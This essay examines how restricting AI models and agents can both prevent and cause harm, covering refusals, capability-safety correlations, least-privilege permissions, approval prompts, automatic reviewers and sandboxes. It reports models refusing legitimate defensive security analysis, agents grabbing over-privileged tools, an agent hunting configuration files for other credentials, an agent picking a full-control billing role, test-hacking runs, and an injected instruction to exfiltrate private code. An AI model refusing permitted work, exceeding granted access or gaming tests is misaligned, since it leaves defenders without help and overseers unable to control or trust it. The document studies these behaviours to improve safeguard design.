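Restricting a model can affect harm from its own mistakes, harm from people who misuse it, and harm it could have helped someone prevent. Tests of filtering and refusals mostly measure misuse. An incident in July 2026 shows how much losing a model's help can matter.

After the intrusion by OpenAI's test agents, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried leading commercial models. The analysis involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

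Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the days it would usually take. Running the model in-house also kept stolen passwords and the attacker's data from leaving the company. Hugging Face doesn't estimate how much time it lost to the blocked requests, so the case doesn't show that they increased the damage. The company says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advises other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

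Suppose a share a of the requests in a field such as cybersecurity comes from attackers. A classifier blocks a share s of their requests and a share f of everyone else's. If each blocked attack request prevents harm H and each blocked legitimate request causes harm K, the classifier lowers expected harm when

a × s × H > (1 − a) × f × K

If 1% of requests come from attackers, and the classifier blocks 90% of those and 30% of all other requests, then H has to be more than 33 times K. That may well be true of help with a serious cyberattack. But if two thirds of the blocked attackers can get the same help from another model, H has to be about 99 times K. Defenders can switch models too, as Hugging Face did, which lowers K. The result depends partly on whether attackers or defenders find it easier to switch.

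A developer can also reduce f by exempting people it trusts. Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Such an exemption helps only defenders who already have access when an attack begins.

Exceptions for trusted users are harder to make when the model never learned the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving these users' models access to a database of dual-use information, since filtered models can still use text they are given. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Both ideas suit a company that controls access to its model. If anyone can download the model, filtering offers more lasting protection than a classifier, but it also denies the knowledge to defenders.

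### Does general competence make a model safer?

Even if removing a particular skill can reduce safety, models that are better at everything may not be safer. The evidence is mixed, partly because "safety" tests measure very different things.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined the results of a dozen ability tests into one general score for each of 26 chat models. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

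| Safety test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −0.67 |

More capable models scored higher on tests of moral knowledge but tended to behave worse in the games and agree more readily with the user. Ren and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because some tests measure knowledge and others measure tendencies, a distinction similar to the one O'Brien and colleagues draw for filtering. Ren and colleagues also warn that developers can present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which they call *safetywashing*.

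Later studies also disagree. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined agents are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents better at following instructions usually planned long computer tasks more safely, but its safety rates exclude runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task.

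*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour on other tests. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers included 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when they increased the number of models from 7 to 18, so a strong correlation among a few models may be very weak evidence.

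Among newer models, the more capable ones aren't clearly safer either. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply human rights to people's particular circumstances, and scores the physical and social harm their answers might do. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

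The models in these correlations differ in much besides competence, including safety training. On *PropensityBench*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high for general quality, but Gemini was among the models most inclined to take dangerous actions, and Claude was much less inclined to take them. More competence can prevent accidents, but it can also make a model better at cheating or at helping an attacker, so a high general score is not a reason to relax other safeguards.

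## How should permissions be set when some of them prevent harm?

An operator should give an agent only the permissions its job needs, but the job includes avoiding mistakes and recovering from them. An agent may need a permission to check its work, ask a question, report a fault or undo a change, even if it could finish the task without it. Permissions are also easier to adjust than a model's knowledge. An operator can narrow a permission, grant it for ten minutes or revoke it, and so rarely has to choose between full access and none.

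### What official guidance recommends

Official advice on agents, which so far is not enforceable, regularly includes least privilege. Researchers, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 put it first among ten principles for managing agents. In their version, an agent's permissions change with its task, and the agent needs explicit authorisation to get more. Singapore's technology regulator tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's industry ministry tells operators not to let agents use administrator privileges.

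The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It puts resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and suggests considering lower-risk options for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies involved, lists privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than it should have, among the risks.

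The Singapore principles also call for rollback, logs and human review of irreversible actions. An agent may need some access for these, such as permission to restore a backup or message a reviewer. An operator who gives an agent only the permissions it needs to finish its task could therefore fail to follow other parts of the same advice.

### A credential the agent never had

The best argument for least privilege is that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however capable it is. An attacker can get past a filter by finding one wording it misses, but withholding the credential works against every wording. Spera's subset theorem is a formal version of this argument.

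Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, makes this argument and measures how much access an organisation could withhold. The test used 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. The riskiest permissions, such as reading the database, counted three times as much as the least risky. Compared with granting every permission, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a small classifier that predicted which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%.

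But the classifier also withheld at least one needed permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should do this in less than 10% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same role with the same thresholds, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary access. The 84.4% figure also counts needed permissions that the classifier withheld, so a classifier that refused everything would score 100%.

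Noyan also tried banning dangerous combinations of permissions. The bans added no measurable protection on top of the classifier. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the access that three departments' limits allowed and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

Attackers can also target the decision to issue a credential. Noyan's classifier reads a task description in ordinary language, and if an attacker can alter that description, the classifier will grant whatever access the altered task seems to need.

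### Do agents use more authority than they need?

Agents often choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after an error. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, and six of the models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in more than 30% of the tasks. Later papers cite this figure as evidence that agents overreach, so the test's design matters.

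Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the company database, bypassing its checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

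The errors explain most of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks without errors on two small Qwen3 models, which used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of them. The published rates therefore apply to agents whose tools keep failing, and are probably much higher than the rates in routine work.

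Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether agents choose better if they know how powerful each tool is. They added a label to each tool's description (such as "administer, cost 9/10"), an instruction to follow least privilege, or both. For four of the eight models, the table shows the percentage of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool too early and the percentage it finished without using one at all.

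| Model | Too early: neither | Too early: labels | Too early: both | Finished without: neither | Finished without: labels | Finished without: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

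The labels mostly changed the order in which Qwen3.5 tried the tools. It tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used a powerful tool, although any ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. The instruction helped more, probably because it told agents to retry. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction alone did at least as well as the instruction and labels together.

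Claude scored low in the last three columns because in most tasks it tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The test counts this as a failure to finish, but an operator might prefer it to having an agent write directly to the database.

Training two small models to refuse harmful requests made them refuse far more often, but it didn't reliably reduce how often they chose powerful tools. One model's rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%, while the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at the choice of tools worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

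The powerful tools were never necessary in these tasks, so removing them would have been right. The experiment can't show what happens when a tool that looks unnecessary is needed to prevent a mistake.

### How can cutting permissions misfire?

People deciding which permissions a task requires usually start with what the agent must do to finish it. Noyan's labels, for example, list the minimum permissions for each task, so a permission that only helped the agent check its work would presumably count as excess. On HiL-Bench, when Claude Opus 4.6 had no inspection tools, it could still ask questions, but it found far fewer of the gaps in its instructions. An operator who saw only that the asking tool worked would not notice the drop.

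An agent that lacks a permission may also look for another way to get access. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Those credentials could have given it broader access than the missing permission would have, even if the original restriction was sensible.

A rough calculation can weigh Noyan's two main results against each other. Suppose an attacker takes over the agent in 0.1% of tasks and does harm in proportion to the agent's access, with full access allowing harm H. Withholding 84.4% of the access then prevents an average harm of 0.000844H per task. Suppose also that an agent without a needed permission finds a harmful workaround 10% of the time, and that each workaround does harm W. With needed permissions missing in 21% of tasks, this adds an average harm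 of 0.021W per task. The restriction is worth having if an attack with full access does more than about 25 times as much harm as a workaround. That seems likely for a payroll system and less likely for a shared calendar. Missing permissions would lead to much less harm if the agent reported them instead of working around them.

### When people approve almost everything

Operators often leave a risky permission in place but require a person to approve each use. This works poorly if requests are frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97% in August of that year.

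Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual.

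Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so having a person approve every command as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The reviewer did worse on a small set of real cases in March, missing 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who reads every command carefully might lose some safety by switching to the reviewer.

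Prompts can even lead to broader access, because users can turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or chosen not to see them again for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. A rule that looks strict may therefore leave many agents with no check.

Operators can reduce permission prompts by changing which actions require approval. A *sandbox* confines an agent to certain files and network addresses, so it can act within those limits without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. OpenAI kept its sandbox and had a second agent review requests to cross its boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*,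 report that sessions then stopped for a person about 200 times less often. The reviewing agent approved around 99% of the requests it saw. OpenAI notes that this changes who approves an action, but not which files and addresses the agent can reach without approval.

Permission settings should be judged by which harmful actions still get through, not by a drop in permission prompts, since an agent with no restrictions would produce none. Sandboxes have gaps too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) says that Anthropic favours fixed limits over relying on prompts alone, but has had to revise its designs after failures, including some through network routes it had deliberately left open.

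People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Anthropic's agent presented, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those rejections were probably about taste or cost, but the difference suggests that operators should have the agent ask for approval of a whole plan or an irreversible step, and rely on the sandbox for other actions.

### Emergency access in hospitals

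Hospitals faced this problem long before AI agents. A patient's record is private, but a doctor who can't open it may give a drug the patient is allergic to. Many hospitals therefore offer "break the glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. A doctor without normal access to a record sees a warning, gives a reason and can then open the record immediately. The system logs the event so someone can review it later. US rules on health data require hospitals to have a procedure for accessing records in an emergency.

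When restrictions get in the way of care, healthcare staff work around them. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel et al., 2015) describes staff who shared passwords, wrote them on notes stuck to computers, and put foam cups over the sensors that would have logged them out. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and observation, so it doesn't show how common each habit is. A shared password is worse than a well-designed exception, because it gives access to more people and makes the log unreliable.

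An operator could give an agent a similar emergency permission, such as pausing a payment system when the agent detects duplicate charges. Fear of losing a job can stop a doctor from opening a neighbour's record out of curiosity, but an agent has no such reason to hold back. An attacker might also fake an emergency. The permission should therefore expire quickly, alert a person each time the agent uses it, and cover only steps that are easy to reverse, which would allow a ten-minute pause in payments but not a refund to every customer.

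### Permissions that grow and shrink

A fixed list of permissions suits an agent with one narrow job, but a coding assistant's needs change from task to task. On the code-hosting site GitHub, one common type of access token gives an assistant about 40 tools in every repository its user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only.

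*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses this example to propose *elastic least privilege*. The agent always has a small *baseline* of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within an *envelope* that its owner sets. Only borrowed permissions draw on the agent's budget, which refills. If the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed. A *ceiling* forbids some combinations of permissions whatever the budget.

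The price depends on how powerful the borrowed permissions are and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. In the example, the ceiling forbids an agent from having all three of the following in one session: text from strangers, private data, and a way to send data out or change something. If the agent has k of the three, the price per minute is

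(total weight of borrowed permissions) / (1 − k/3)

Repeated requests raise the price further. An assistant that has read public issues already has k = 1. The price of reading a public repository's code is then 1/(2/3) = 1.5 units per minute. Also borrowing permission to write to the repository raises k to 2 and the weight to 4, so the price rises to 4/(1/3) = 12 units per minute.

In an illustrative simulation, the agent first borrows read access to find out why a program won't build, then borrows write access for six minutes to fix it. This uses 93 units, while borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In another task, the agent encounters a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent reads eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but it can't publish any of them because that would exceed the ceiling.

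These results come from calculations, not tests of a real system. The results on tool labels suggest that agents won't use prices well without further instructions. A price also reflects only the harm a permission could do, so an agent trying to save budget might skip a check that needs extra access. An operator can avoid this by putting permissions to check, report and restore in the baseline, which also keeps them available after an attacker has drained the budget.

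The design includes a regular review that proposes removing baseline permissions the agent hasn't used. This would catch many excess permissions, since accounts in one study of cloud services used only 1% of theirs. But an agent may go a year without restoring a backup and then need to. The reviewer should judge a permission like this by whether it would work in an emergency, not by how often the agent has used it.

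### What can several agents do together?

A group of agents can have too much power even when each agent's permissions are limited. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes looking at an agent's permissions together with those of other agents it could influence. For example, an agent that can't open the payroll may be able to persuade another agent to approve someone's access to it.

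Parisel draws a link from one agent to another if they can exchange messages, or if the first can write something the second reads, and if their permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. Distance depends on the smallest unit that contains both resources. If that unit is D levels below the top of the organisation, the distance is

F / 2^(2D + 1)

where F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Suppose a coding agent can message an agent that pays suppliers. Only the company as a whole contains both the code and the payments, so D is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. For two agents whose work stays within one team two levels down, it is at most 2/32, or about 0.06. If the security team sets the threshold at 0.4, only the first pair gets a link and therefore a closer look.

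The model treats every message channel as two-way because a reply can carry injected instructions. This precaution is sensible, but it makes a channel for reporting faults look the same as one for giving orders. Adding a permission can lengthen a distance or create a link but never shorten or remove one, so the method can't show that a reporting channel prevents harm. An operator could use the method to find risky channels and then narrow them, for example by sending fault reports to a person.

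Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of an agent's individually permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Least autonomy is an early attempt to find harmful combinations of these actions before an agent runs, but nobody has yet shown how many real incidents it would have caught.

### Reviewing one agent's permissions

Suppose a small online shop uses an agent to fix bugs in its website. For each permission, the shop can ask what harm it enables, what harm it prevents, whether a narrower permission would prevent the same harm, and how the agent behaves in tests with and without it.

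| Permission | Harm it enables | Harm it prevents | Narrower form | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code and bug reports | Leaked code, planted instructions | Changes based on wrong assumptions | This website's code only | Claude Opus 4.6 noticed far fewer gaps without inspection tools |
| Change code | Faulty or malicious changes | Bugs that stay unfixed | A separate copy that a person reviews | No direct comparison |
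| Edit tests | Hidden failures | Faulty tests that mislead later work | Read-only tests and a way to report faults | Read-only tests blocked these edits without hurting honest work |
| Report a fault | Wasted time, leaks in the report | Cheating to pass a faulty test | One recipient inside the company | With a written policy, hacked runs fell from 9.7% to 5.3% |
| Search the web | Planted instructions, leaked data | Invented or outdated functions | Approved documentation sites | Coding errors halved for GPT-5.2 but not for Claude Opus 4.5 |
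| Read customer records | Leaked personal data | Updates that fail on real data | Column names and made-up records | No direct comparison |
| Restore a backup | Lost recent orders | Lasting damage from a bad update | Restore to a copy, with no power to delete backups | No direct comparison |

Narrowing a permission often resolves the conflict between the harm it prevents and the harm it allows. For web access, OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The agent can still look up a function, but it is harder for an attacker to receive stolen data.

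Customer records are a harder case because both the benefit and the danger of access are large. Suppose that without access, the agent breaks the database in 4% of updates, and each break does 100 units of harm. With full access, it breaks the database in 1% of updates, because it can see unusual entries such as names without a surname. But there is also a 0.05% chance that it leaks the records, which would do 10,000 units of harm. If it sees only column names and made-up records, it breaks the database in 1.5% of updates and has no real customer records to leak.

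| Access to customer records | Harm from broken updates | Harm from leaks | Total per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Full | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Column names and made-up records | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Full access prevents the most mistakes but still makes the agent more dangerous than no access does. An operator who compared only those two options would remove the permission and miss the safest choice, which is partial access.

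The operator can test how each kind of access affects the rate of broken updates. The shop would need about 670 trial updates with each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 1.5%. It should run them on a copy of the website and also count how many bugs the agent fixes. Leaks are too rare to measure this way. Even if 1,000 trials produced none, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, an expected harm of 30 units per update. For rare and severe harm, the operator has to judge a permission by what it makes possible.

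The operator should also consider the permissions together. Bug reports come from strangers, customer records are private, and web search can send data out. An agent with access to all three has everything an attacker needs to steal the records, even if each permission seems reasonable on its own. Replacing the real records with made-up ones removes that combination.

### Can "it improves safety" excuse any permission?

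Almost any request for access can be presented as protective. An agent could ask for administrator rights to "check that everything is secure", and a company could use the same argument to justify giving its product access to every customer's files. If operators accepted this reasoning, the principle of least privilege would restrict very little.

Whoever wants the permission should have to name the harm it prevents and show that a narrower permission wouldn't prevent it. Administrator rights fail this test if the agent only needs to read a list of settings. In a case Anthropic describes, someone asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. The automatic reviewer blocked the agent's choice because the role went far beyond the request.

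The agent's own explanation shouldn't count as evidence, since an injected instruction can supply a convincing one. Anthropic's reviewer sees only the user's messages and the actions the agent tries to take, not the agent's messages. In the elastic design, Parkinson and colleagues want the permission system to give the owner a description written from its own records, such as the task and the exact access requested.

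Operators should withhold some permissions even if they would prevent a few mistakes. If misuse would be irreversible and far worse than the mistakes, as with deleting every backup, no practical test could show that misuse is rare enough. For other permissions, least privilege remains the right default when there is no evidence either way. An operator can grant a protective permission for a trial period, compare results with and without it, and repeat the comparison when the model changes. If a newer model makes as few mistakes without the permission as with it, the operator can withdraw it.
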